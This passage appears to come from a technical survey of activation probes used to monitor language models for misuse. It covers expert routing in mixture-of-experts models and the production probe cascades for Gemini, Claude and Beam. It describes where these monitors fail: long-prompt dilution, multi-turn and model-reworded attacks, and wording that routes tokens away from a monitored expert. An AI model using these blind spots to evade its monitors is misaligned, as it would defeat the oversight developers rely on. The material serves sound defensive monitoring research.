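Expert R runs exactly when the bits agree. Suppose R always adds the same vector to the residual stream, and experts P and Q add nothing in that vector's direction. A linear probe after this layer can then read whether the bits agree, although no linear probe before the layer could. Routing can therefore make a feature linearly readable, as an ordinary feed-forward network can.

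A linear router does not guarantee that a linear probe can read features the router doesn't use. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, has 64 experts per layer and activations with 2,048 dimensions. Each layer's 64 routing scores depend on at most 64 directions, so at least 1,984 dimensions have no effect on the routing in that layer. A direction for harmful intent could lie entirely within those dimensions, where a probe might read it perfectly even though it doesn't affect the scores. The model could also store harmful intent there nonlinearly. The router is a linear interface of the kind that Saurez and colleagues describe, so it favours linear encoding only for features that affect its scores.

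### Explaining the router's choices

Lasy and colleagues investigated what determines which experts process a token in OLMoE-1B-7B, which runs 8 of its 64 experts for each token, and in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which runs 4 of 32. They described the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct an activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is a candidate feature. The dictionary for gpt-oss-20b had 131,072 entries, of which about 128 were active at a time.

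They then fitted a logistic regression for each expert to predict from these features whether the router would choose that expert. They scored the predictions with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that are predicted). The table gives results for one layer of each model.

| Basis for the prediction | OLMoE-1B-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
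|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Current and previous token | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Largest coordinates of the activation | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Largest principal components | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.74 | 0.73 |

A linear classifier could reproduce the router's scores exactly from the router's own input. The autoencoders lose some information, and they read the stream before the layer's attention step, while the router acts after it. This may explain why these results are far from 1. Results ranged from 0.44 to 0.79 across layers of gpt-oss-20b.

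Routing depends on many features at once. At layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, F1 was 0.28 when the classifier could use only one active feature per token and 0.79 when it could use all of them. The features that matter to one expert are often unrelated. Lasy and colleagues grouped features by meaning into about 50 clusters and found that an expert's 20 most important features fell into about 11 of them. If the expert had a single subject, they would all fall into one cluster, while 20 random features would fall into about 17. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responded to words for bruises and other injuries, to program code, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes.

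Unrelated features may share an expert because they seldom occur together and so rarely interfere. Another possible cause is a training penalty that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. If a training batch covers few subjects, this penalty forces text on one subject into many experts. This second explanation seems weaker for OLMoE-1B-7B, whose batches had about 4 million tokens and probably covered many subjects.

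RouterInterp turns these findings into readable descriptions. A language model receives passages for each expert's 45 most important features and describes when the expert runs. These include passages where the feature is active but the router chose other experts. Another model uses the description to pick out new passages where the expert runs. The average F1 was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE-1B-7B, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for lists of each expert's most frequent tokens. Picking every passage would have scored 0.26. The descriptions therefore help predict when an expert runs, but in a similar version of the gpt-oss-20b test, slightly more than half of the passages picked were wrong.

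### Neurons inside experts

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) probed the hidden units, or neurons, inside experts and compared them with those in dense models, using 12 models in total. Each probe could read only k neurons of a feed-forward network. For each concept, they selected the k neurons whose average values differed most between positive and negative tokens, then fitted a logistic regression to those neurons. The 58 concepts were parts of speech and properties of LaTeX, code and ordinary text, and none related to safety.

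Single-neuron probes on experts often had an F1 close to 1, while those on dense models scored much lower. The gap was smaller when the probes could use more neurons. Scores were higher for models that ran a smaller share of their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of them for each token, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 25%. Total size does not seem to explain the advantage, because OLMoE-1B-7B also scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which is about as large and uses seven times as many parameters for each token.

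However, the comparison favours expert models in ways unrelated to how they represent concepts. Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer of each dense model but the best single expert in any layer of each expert model. OLMoE-1B-7B, with 16 layers of 64 experts, had 1,024 candidates for every concept, while a dense model had only one per layer. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it. The samples were half positive before routing, but the router could leave an expert with mostly positive tokens. If 90% were positive, a probe that labelled every token positive would have an F1 of 0.95.

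### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then labeled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE-1B-7B, three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They measured an expert's effect on a token by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, gᵢ|Eᵢ(x)|. They gave a language model the 20 passages where this length was greatest, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and had it write a one-sentence label. They then had a model use the label to distinguish ten passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were.

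Most experts had an F1 above 0.8. Scores were highest in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model with the sparsest routing, where they often exceeded 0.9. The labels were usually narrow. For example, one expert closed brackets in LaTeX, and another completed the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts.

Herbst and colleagues tested whether the labels of 30 experts in OLMoE-1B-7B predicted what those experts do by writing new sentences from the labels. For example, they expected one expert to act at "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time. But only 8 of the 64 experts in a layer run for each token, so almost any expert that runs will be among the top eight. An average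 expert is also left out 87.5% of the time anyway. The test therefore mainly shows that the labels help predict when an expert will run.

Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method to their own test and got much lower scores, 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE-1B-7B. In OLMoE-1B-7B, 19% of the labels scored zero. Their test was harder than the one Herbst and colleagues used. Herbst and colleagues drew their positive passages from those where the expert had its strongest effects. These passages made up half of the sample, so answering "yes" every time would score 0.67. Lasy and colleagues drew theirs from passages where the router sent any token to the expert, made only 15% of the sample positive and told the judging model to be stricter.

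The two results are compatible if a label describes an expert's strongest effects but omits much of what it ordinarily does. An expert that closes LaTeX brackets may also process many tokens unrelated to LaTeX. A monitoring team therefore cannot assume that an expert labelled "weapons" runs only on text about weapons, or that all such text reaches it. Herbst and colleagues advise treating the labels as tentative.

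### A readable expert is not a readable direction

A clean neuron or a good label doesn't show that a linear probe can read a feature in the residual stream. A probe can combine all the coordinates of an activation, while the neuron tests measure only whether one or a few are enough. Suppose that "weapons" adds (1, 1) to an activation and "cooking" adds (1, −1). Neither coordinate responds only to "weapons", but a probe with weights (1, 1) gives 2 for "weapons" and 0 for "cooking". A dense model whose neurons each respond to many concepts may therefore be as easy to probe as an expert model.

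A clean neuron inside an expert may also leave only a weak signal in the stream. Suppose a neuron has the value 1 whenever its expert receives a token about weapons, and then adds a vector v to the expert's output. If the expert's router weight is 0.6 on one such token and 0.1 on another, the neuron adds 0.6v and 0.1v to the stream. It adds nothing for tokens about weapons that go to other experts, and another expert may add a vector that partly cancels v. The feature could still be readable in the stream if attention or earlier layers have put it there.

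Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, found a similar gap between routing and content in small image networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts, two of which ran for each image. The router's score for an expert was not linearly related to the strength of that expert's response. One expert seemed to respond most strongly to pictures of deer, but a more varied set of images showed that it responded most strongly to grainy textures. When they sent every image through every expert in a four-expert network, linear classifiers separated pairs of object categories about equally well from each expert's output, even though the experts responded most strongly to different images. The images that most strongly activate an expert are therefore a poor guide to what a probe can read from it. The router in these models was a small convolutional network, so the argument from a linear router does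 not apply. Tangtartharakul and Storrs also warn that their findings may not extend to large commercial models.

### Three places to attach a probe

In one layer of OLMoE-1B-7B, a probe would have these options:

| What the probe reads | Numbers per token | Share of tokens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 2,048 | 100% | Contributions from many layers and experts can interfere |
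| One expert's output | 2,048 | 12.5% on average | Has nothing to read when the expert does not run |
| Router scores | 64 | 100% | Misses features that the router ignores |

If an expert ran on one token in eight, the average rate, a monitor that reads only that expert at the last token of a prompt would have no reading for seven out of eight prompts. Collecting the same number of training examples would also take about eight times as much text. The router chooses experts by content, so the missing prompts would not be a random sample, and someone trying to evade the monitor might find a wording that sends the important tokens to other experts. Reading the weighted sum of all the chosen experts' outputs avoids these gaps.

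Router scores are available at every token and take little space to store. But a linear probe on them is only a restricted probe on the activation. If W is the router's matrix and v holds the probe's weights, then

v·(Wx) = (Wᵀv)·x

so the probe on the scores does the same as a probe on x with weights Wᵀv. At the same layer, it can't separate two classes better than the best linear probe on x, though having fewer weights may help it when examples are scarce. A record of which experts ran can occasionally reveal more, as in the example where expert R ran only when the bits agreed.

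Routing seems to carry only a modest signal about whether a request is harmful. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, compared how Mixtral 8x7B-Instruct routes benign and harmful prompts. The model used most experts for both kinds, and only a limited number clearly more for one kind. A probe that combined many experts' router scores could do better than the results for any single expert suggest, but the study gives little reason to probe router scores instead of the residual stream.

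The residual stream is the safest of the three places to put a first monitor. It is available at every token, and developers can use the same kind of probe there as on a dense model.

### Truth probes on expert and dense models

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) provides the closest direct comparison. Wu and Wei fitted linear probes to the residual stream at the last token to separate true statements from false ones, using up to a million labelled examples. The statements came in pairs, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps", so a probe could not separate them using general differences in wording.

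Within each family of dense models, the probe's error (1 − AUROC) fell with the number of parameters N roughly as

E = A N^(−α)

where A and α differ between families. Wu and Wei used these curves to predict the error for dense models as large as an expert model's total parameter count, and for dense models as large as its active count, the parameters it uses for each token. (Qwen3.5 models also mix attention with fixed-state layers, so "dense" here means only that they have no experts.)

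| Expert model | Measured error | Predicted for a dense model of the total size | Predicted for a dense model of the active size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 0.044 | 0.028 | 0.089 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.131 |

Solving the same formula for N gives the size of the dense model that would have the measured error. That size is about 13 billion parameters for the Qwen model, which has 35 billion total and 3 billion active, and about 15 billion for the Gemma model, which has 26 billion total and 4 billion active. Truth was therefore much easier to read than expected from the number of active parameters alone.

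It is less clear that the experts made truth harder to read than in a dense model of the same total size. The two measured errors were 0.016 and 0.015 above the predictions for such dense models, but actual dense models also differed from their family's curve by up to 0.018. For Qwen3.5, the prediction is also extrapolated from models with at most 9 billion parameters. The dense Qwen3.5-27B had an error of 0.036, which is closer than the prediction to the expert model's 0.044. But the 27B model had received further training after the base stage, which lowered the error in the two other families where Wu and Wei compared models before and after such training.

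Wu and Wei also tested three mixture-of-experts models that had no dense family to compare them with. All three use about 3 billion parameters per token, yet their errors ranged from 0.058 for Nemotron-3 Nano to 0.092 for Kimi-Linear. Differences between families can therefore be larger than the gap between a mixture-of-experts model and a dense one of the same total size.

These tests cover only truth, and only in base models. There appears to be no equally close comparison for harmful intent or deception. Probes can work on large mixture-of-experts models. Beam-501B-A23B has a misuse probe, and the strongest probes in *Telling FIBS* detected hidden side tasks in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with an AUROC of 0.987. But those strongest probes were nonlinear, and the Qwen model has no dense counterpart of similar size.

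A better test would be to train a mixture-of-experts model and two dense models on the same text, with one dense model matching its total parameter count and the other matching its active parameter count. Fitting the same harm and deception probes to all three would show whether the experts themselves affect how well the probes work.

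## Probes in deployed systems

A probe that monitors a large commercial model may have to read a million tokens, and a false alarm can interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic's monitor for Claude uses a linear probe. The probes for Google DeepMind's Gemini and Reflection AI's Beam pass each activation through a small nonlinear network and then combine information from many tokens.

### Combining scores from many tokens

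A probe gives each token a score, and a monitor has to combine these scores into one decision about the whole prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this. It tests probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using activations from the layer halfway through the model. The results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

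Let x_j be the activation for token j in a prompt of n tokens. The simplest method averages the scores of a linear probe:

mean = (1/n) Σⱼ w·x_j

A second linear method keeps an exponential moving average (EMA), in which the newest token counts for half, and takes the highest value that the average reaches:

e_j = 0.5 w·x_j + 0.5 e_{j−1}, EMA score = maxⱼ e_j

The other probes first pass each activation through a two-layer nonlinear network, which turns x_j into a shorter vector y_j. An attention probe then learns two vectors, q to decide how much each token counts and v to score it:

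attention = Σⱼ exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σⱼ exp(q·y_j)

Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe drops the weights and keeps only the highest-scoring token:

MultiMax = maxⱼ v·y_j

Both usually have several such heads, whose results they add together.

Suppose a prompt contains five harmful tokens in a row, each scoring 4, and every other token scores −1. In the attention probe, q·y is 8 for the harmful tokens and 0 for the rest. The monitor flags any prompt that scores above 0.

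| Tokens in the prompt | Mean | EMA | Attention | MultiMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 3.84 | 3.99 | 4 |
| 1,000 | −0.98 | 3.84 | 3.69 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 3.84 | −0.93 | 4 |

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens fails on long prompts because harmless tokens outnumber harmful ones. A lower threshold would not help, since five harmful tokens in a million raise the average by only 0.000025, far less than the variation between harmless prompts. Weighting the scores by attention works on longer prompts because each harmful token counts about 3,000 times as much as a harmless one, but about 60,000 harmless tokens are enough to cancel out five harmful ones.

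Taking a maximum avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely. If one harmless token in ten million scores above the threshold, and such errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.01% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and almost 10% for a prompt of a million. The EMA has the same weakness, because a single stray token with a score of 4 lifts it from −1 to 1.5.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise between averaging token scores and taking their maximum. It computes the attention-weighted average score in every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. The five harmful tokens still score about 4 at any prompt length. A stray token with a score of 4 and no extra attention weight gives its window an average of only −0.5.

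### Errors on Gemini by kind of prompt

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on only 3,175 examples, all short prompts except for 41 multi-turn conversations. They tested the probes on other kinds of prompt, including long ones that typically had more than 900,000 tokens, mostly of program code. The table shows the error rates of four probes and of Gemini 2.5 Flash when it classifies the prompt by reading its text.

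| | Linear, mean | Linear, EMA | Attention | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | | | |
| Ordinary coding, short | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary coding, long | 0.5 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Security questions | 11.4 | 16.8 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Security, several turns | 8.2 | 75.4 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | | |
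| Short | 13.7 | 11.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long | 99.1 | 1.7 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Several turns | 63.3 | 5.4 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Reworded by a model | 47.6 | 14.2 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The two linear probes were trained in the same way and differ only in how they combine token scores. Switching from the mean to the EMA reduced the share of long attacks missed from 99% to 2%. Most of the evidence was therefore linearly readable at individual tokens, and averaging had hidden it. But the EMA also flagged 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about security. (That last figure probably rests on just 61 conversations, because every percentage in its row is a multiple of 1/61.)

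Adding long prompts to the training data can also solve the problem. An attention probe trained this way did about as well as the selected probe, missing only 1.3% of long attacks and flagging 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Training it cost 22 times as much, because the activations for long prompts do not fit in the memory of the chips used for training.

No probe did best on every kind of prompt. The selected probe did well on long prompts but missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and 42% of the attacks that another model had reworded. Changing how a probe combines its scores evidently does not make up for every difference between its training data and the prompts it is later used on.

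To rank the probes, Kramár and colleagues combined the nine error rates into a weighted average. The stated weights are 50 for flagging ordinary prompts, 5 for missing attacks and 2 for flagging harmless security prompts, but the reported totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. Among the linear probes, the reported totals are 6.2% for the mean and 8.6% for the EMA, whereas the stated weights would give 12.3% and 8.5%, putting the EMA ahead. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest total under either weighting. Its reported total is 2.0%, compared with 2.6% for the selected probe, which costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

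These results probably understate what linear probes can do. When Kramár and colleagues tried their methods on nine public datasets with Gemma 2 9B, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81. Earlier researchers had reached 0.95 on the same datasets with logistic regression. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings that they had tuned for probes with many more parameters.

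### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe is cheap enough to run on every prompt, while a language model makes fewer errors on some kinds of prompt but costs far more. A cascade combines them by using two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at most τ₁, the monitor lets the prompt through.
- If the score is at least τ₂, the monitor flags the prompt.
- If the score lies between them, a language model decides.

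Kramár and colleagues choose the thresholds by starting with a cascade that sends every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe decide the prompts with the lowest and highest scores, adding more step by step from whichever end adds the least error per language model call saved. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe is right about a prompt that the language model gets wrong.

The best cascade of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either alone. This cascade sent about 8% of prompts to the language model according to the paper's main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. Another cascade, which cost one-fiftieth as much to run as the language model, also did better than the language model alone. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, that cascade must have sent only about 2% of prompts to the language model. The error bars are wide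 and most overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

### A linear probe over all layers of Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's cascade, whose first stage is a linear probe. The system screens both the user's prompts and the model's answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) had already found that linear probes could match a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

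The newer probe joins the activations from all layers into one long vector and computes a single weighted sum for each token. During training, it averages these sums over the last 16 tokens so one unusual token can't determine the result. In deployment, it uses an exponential moving average instead, because that requires storing only one number.

Training has to deal with labels that apply to an entire exchange. A harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, and the monitor has to judge the opening before it has seen the rest. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe to give harmless openings high scores whenever something harmful followed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token in proportion to

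exp(z_t)

where z_t is the averaged score at token t. If the opening scores −5 and a later passage scores 3, each token in the passage counts about 3,000 times as much as one in the opening. In a harmless exchange, the same rule concentrates training on the highest scores, which are the likeliest false alarms.

The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. With thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of recorded attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded despite the probe. The probe did worse without the averaging, without the weighting, or with fewer layers. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. These tests used at most 20,000 tokens per exchange, so they give little evidence of how the probe would perform on prompts as long as those in the Gemini study.

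In production, the probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious exchanges to the classifier based on Haiku. The final score for these exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The two tend to make different mistakes, and in tests their combination performed better than either one alone. During a month of real traffic, the probe sent on about 5.5% of exchanges, but the system would have refused only 0.05%, or fewer than one in a hundred of those sent on. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation.

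Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to break the system, and five in 569,000 attempts against an earlier cascade without a probe. The rates are 0.005 and 0.009 per thousand attempts, but one case is too few to show that the difference is real.

### A recurrent probe for Beam

Beam has 501.3 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token, according to EconoTimes' *Reflection AI Makes Beam Weights Available for Download to Developers* (2026). It is a transformer with mixture-of-experts layers, a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, and RMSNorm before each attention and feed-forward step. Its serving settings reserve memory separately for full and sliding-window attention, which suggests some layers attend only to recent tokens.

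Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe with 349,697 parameters for this model. It reads the residual stream as it enters block 26, so it has a reading for every token whichever experts the router chooses. At each token it takes these steps:

1. **RMSNorm** normalizes the activation.
2. **A linear projection** reduces the 5,120 coordinates to 64 weighted sums. It contains about 94% of the probe's parameters.
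3. **GELU**, a smooth relative of ReLU, makes these 64 features nonlinear functions of the activation.
4. **A minGRU**, a simplified version of the GRU, updates a state of 128 numbers.
5. **A logistic output** turns a weighted sum of the state into a score between 0 and 1.

Each number h in the minGRU's state follows the rule

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_{t−1} + g_t c_t

where the gate g_t, between 0 and 1, and the new content c_t both depend on the current token's 64 features. An EMA is the special case in which g_t is always the same. With a learned gate, the probe can store a harmful request with a gate of 0.9 and then keep 61% of it through 500 tokens with gates of 0.001. The EMA in the Gemini study would lose half of it at the very next token.

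Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on 52,387 conversations, many of them with AI agents that wrote code or used other tools. A language model had split each conversation into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation, and labelled each one as harmful or harmless under a policy on cyberattacks. The training data contained about a million chunks.

Alfano and colleagues set the alarm thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks. Kimi K3, which read the same chunks as text along with the conversation so far, caught 72.7%. The probe also flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3, so the difference in detection rates somewhat overstates the probe's advantage. The probe still did better when they compared the monitors at equal false positive rates.

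The probe's advantage over Kimi K3 also depended on the unit counted. When a monitor only had to flag that a conversation contained harm, the probe caught 94.1% of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The probe was mainly better at locating the harm within a conversation. It had learned to do this from labels made under the same policy that the test used, while Kimi K3 had only a written prompt.

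Alfano and colleagues tested the probe on a record of 15,507 attempts to misuse Beam. The share that succeeded without the probe raising an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker had never faced the probe, so it could not adapt. The probe reduced Beam's output speed by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users when it ran on its own GPU, and by 4.8% when it shared one with Beam.

### What memory adds to a probe

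Alfano and colleagues trained six kinds of probe on the same labels. The table shows a partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates up to 10% and is rescaled so that guessing still scores 0.5.

| Monitor | Harmful chunks | Whole conversations | Single requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| minGRU | 0.884 | 0.950 | 0.867 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.878 | 0.947 | not tested |
| Attention to recent tokens, plus minGRU | 0.875 | 0.949 | not tested |
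| Attention to all earlier tokens | 0.871 | 0.951 | not tested |
| Token by token, no memory | 0.835 | 0.939 | 0.866 |
| Attention with a fixed query | 0.786 | 0.930 | 0.873 |
| Kimi K3, reading text | 0.781 | 0.910 | 0.877 |

The probe without memory applies a nonlinear step to each activation and scores each one separately. On single requests, it matched the minGRU almost exactly. On whole conversations, it was slightly behind, catching 92.7% of harmful ones compared with 94.1%. Its false alarm rate on 3,217 real coding sessions was also similar, at 0.65% compared with 0.56%. Memory clearly helped only in finding the harmful chunks within a conversation, where the probe without memory caught 83.3%.

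A probe without memory can do this well because Beam's attention layers have already brought information from earlier tokens into the current activation. The probe needs its own memory only for evidence that Beam hasn't brought forward in a form the probe can read.

The probe with a fixed query, which resembles the attention probe in the Gemini study, did worse than the probe without memory, flagging 16.7% of harmless chunks at the main threshold compared with 8.7%. One likely reason is that its weighted average covers the whole conversation with no decay over time, so a harmful request continues to raise the scores of the harmless chunks that follow.

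The labels mattered more than the kind of probe. When Alfano and colleagues trained a minGRU with one label per conversation instead of one per chunk, its partial AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.641 on harmful requests but rose slightly, from 0.947 to 0.958, on whole conversations. The amount of data also mattered, since the minGRU and the probe without memory performed about equally well with 10,000 labelled chunks. A developer with only a few thousand examples, as in the Gemini study, might gain little from a recurrent probe.

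Block 26 did best in validation for some kinds of probe, and block 30 did best for others, including the probe without memory. Alfano and colleagues tried only blocks 23, 26 and 30, and do not report how many blocks Beam has. A developer therefore cannot convert these block numbers into a relative depth to try on another model.

### Two reasons to replace a linear probe

Alfano and colleagues list the designs of earlier probes, some of them for problems other than misuse:

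| Probe | Step applied to each activation | How it combines tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misuse probe | Linear | Rolling average or EMA |
| A probe for signs of misalignment | Linear | Not at all |
| A probe for invented names and other entities | Linear | Not at all |
| Kelp, a monitor for streamed text | Linear | Recurrent unit |
| Google DeepMind's misuse probe | Nonlinear | Attention in windows, then the maximum |
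| OpenAI's activation classifiers | Nonlinear | Attention that fades with distance |
| Reflection AI's misuse probe | Nonlinear | minGRU |

The top three are fully linear. Kelp begins with a linear projection, but its recurrent unit makes the final score nonlinear. The bottom three are nonlinear from the start.

These companies might replace a linear probe because the features they care about are not linearly readable. Harm might depend, for example, on an XOR-like combination within a single activation. But a feature may also be linearly readable at each token while the evidence for it is spread thinly over a prompt or buried in a long one. The monitor then needs a better way to combine scores across tokens, but the step applied to each activation can stay linear.

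Combining scores can be a linear operation. Sums, averages and the current value of an exponential moving average are weighted sums of the activations. Taking a maximum is not linear, and neither is attention, because its weights depend on the activations. A sum can raise an alarm when no single token would, for example if 20 tokens each add 1 to the total and the threshold is 10.

Most of the evidence from these systems concerns how a probe combines tokens. On Gemini, changing only this step let a linear probe find nearly all the long attacks it had missed. On Beam, the minGRU did better on chunks than the probe without memory. Both had a nonlinear step, so the difference probably comes from the minGRU's memory, although the two probes also differed in width and layer.

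There is much less evidence that the features are nonlinear at a single token. To test this, a developer would compare a linear and a nonlinear probe that read the same layer and combine tokens in the same way. When Kramár and colleagues moved from linear probes to attention probes, they changed both how the probe reads each token and how it combines tokens, and their linear probes were poorly tuned. Alfano and colleagues did not test a strictly linear probe. The closest comparison is in *Telling FIBS*, where nonlinear probes beat linear ones on Kimi K3 when both were averaged over layers.

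Anthropic's probe may not need a nonlinear step because it reads every layer. If a feature is XOR-like at one layer but linearly readable at a later one, a linear probe over all layers can read it from the later layer. A probe on the earlier layer alone would have to do the nonlinear computation.

### Why the three systems cannot be ranked by architecture

The three monitors read different models, and they also differ in almost everything else. Anthropic's checks whole exchanges for help with weapons, Google's checks only prompts for cyberattacks, and Reflection AI's checks both requests and answers for cyberattacks. Their false alarm rates aren't comparable either, because Anthropic reports the share of all traffic refused, while Reflection AI reports the share of harmless conversations flagged at least once. Beam's high detection rate is therefore not evidence that mixture-of-experts models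 are easier to probe.

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on a second model, Gemma 2 9B. The ordinary attention probe that had failed on Gemini's long prompts was among the best there. But they also used different tasks, on which the training and test examples came from the same source, so the change in ranking may have nothing to do with the model.

Alfano and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They trained one probe on conversations generated by Beam and another on conversations generated by DeepSeek V4.1, then tested both on Beam's. The first had a partial AUROC of 0.926 and the second 0.897. However, they ran all the conversations through Beam to get the activations, so the comparison varied which model wrote the training text, not which model the probe read. Researchers could run the same conversations through a dense transformer or a hybrid model and fit a new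 probe to each with the same labels. That would remove most of the differences between the three monitors, though not the differences in how the models were trained.

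## What a change of architecture asks of a monitoring plan

A developer who replaces a monitored model can't wait for such a comparison. The old monitor consists of a place to read activations, a set of probe weights, a threshold and a rule for combining information across tokens, and a new architecture can disrupt any of these independently. It can also make the feature harder to read.

| What can change | Test that reveals it | Does refitting the probe cure it? |
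|---|---|---|
| Attachment point | Fit new probes at several depths and places | Only at a place where the feature is readable |
| Direction | Compare the old weights with newly fitted ones | Yes |
| Score scale | Count how often harmless traffic passes the old threshold | Unnecessary, because a new threshold is enough |
| Separation between classes | Measure how many harmful prompts the probe catches at a fixed false positive rate | Only if the old direction was the cause |
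| Spread of evidence over tokens | Move the same request to different positions in long prompts | Not by itself, since the rule for combining tokens may have to change |

The order matters, because a probe in the wrong place will fail all the later tests too.

### Finding the feature again

A new model may have no counterpart to "the residual stream at layer 20". It may have several residual streams, a recurrent state or separate expert outputs. Even if it has a single stream, the best depth for a probe can be very different, as it was between Pythia and Mamba.

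The old probe's weights will almost certainly fail on a model trained from scratch. Training starts from random numbers, and nothing makes two runs use the same directions for the same features. If the new activations have a different number of coordinates, the developer can't compute the old score at all. An AUROC near 0.5 for the old weights is therefore no evidence that the new model lacks the feature, and the developer has to fit a new probe to test for it.

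Fitting a probe requires labels, and some carry over to a new model better than others. "Asks for help with a cyberattack" describes a text, so the developer can run the old prompts through the new model and keep the old labels. "The model is lying" depends on what a particular model believes and does, so that label requires new transcripts. Even for misuse, it helps to have text written by the monitored model, as Alfano and colleagues found with Beam.

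To test how evidence spreads over tokens, a developer could place each harmful request at the end of a long harmless prompt, then 1,000 tokens before the end, then 100,000. Suppose a probe on the last token misses the distant requests. If the probe still gives a high score at the request, the model has represented the harm but not carried that information to the last token, and a monitor that scores every token would catch it. If the score is low there too, the probe is failing to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and combining token scores differently will not help.

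### An illustrative recalibration

A made-up example shows why a developer needs more than one number to tell these failures apart. Suppose a probe's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for both classes, with a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and d for harmful ones. With a threshold t,

false alarms = 1 − Φ(t), share caught = Φ(d − t), AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

On the old model, d is 3. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of harmless prompts and catches 91% of harmful ones. The table shows how the probe performs on a new model if the threshold stays at 1.645, and what share of harmful prompts it catches once the developer resets the threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts again.

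| On the new model | AUROC | False alarms, old threshold | Caught, old threshold | Caught, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.98 | 5% | 91% | 91% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 0.98 | 12.6% | 97% | 91% |
| Only harmless scores rise by 0.5 | 0.96 | 12.6% | 91% | 80% |
| Harmful scores fall by 1 | 0.92 | 5% | 64% | 64% |

A million harmless prompts set off 126,000 alarms, up from 50,000, whether all scores rise together or only those of harmless prompts do. A new threshold fully restores the old performance in the first case but not in the second. Because the alarm rate on harmless prompts is the same in both, the developer also has to test harmful prompts to tell them apart.

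When the probe's scores on harmful prompts fall, the alarm rate on harmless traffic doesn't change, so a team that watches only that rate wouldn't notice the problem. The AUROC of 0.92 is hardly alarming either, even though the share of harmful prompts that the probe misses has risen from 9% to 36%. The loss is worse at stricter thresholds. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the probe would catch 46% of harmful prompts on the old model but only 14% on the new one.

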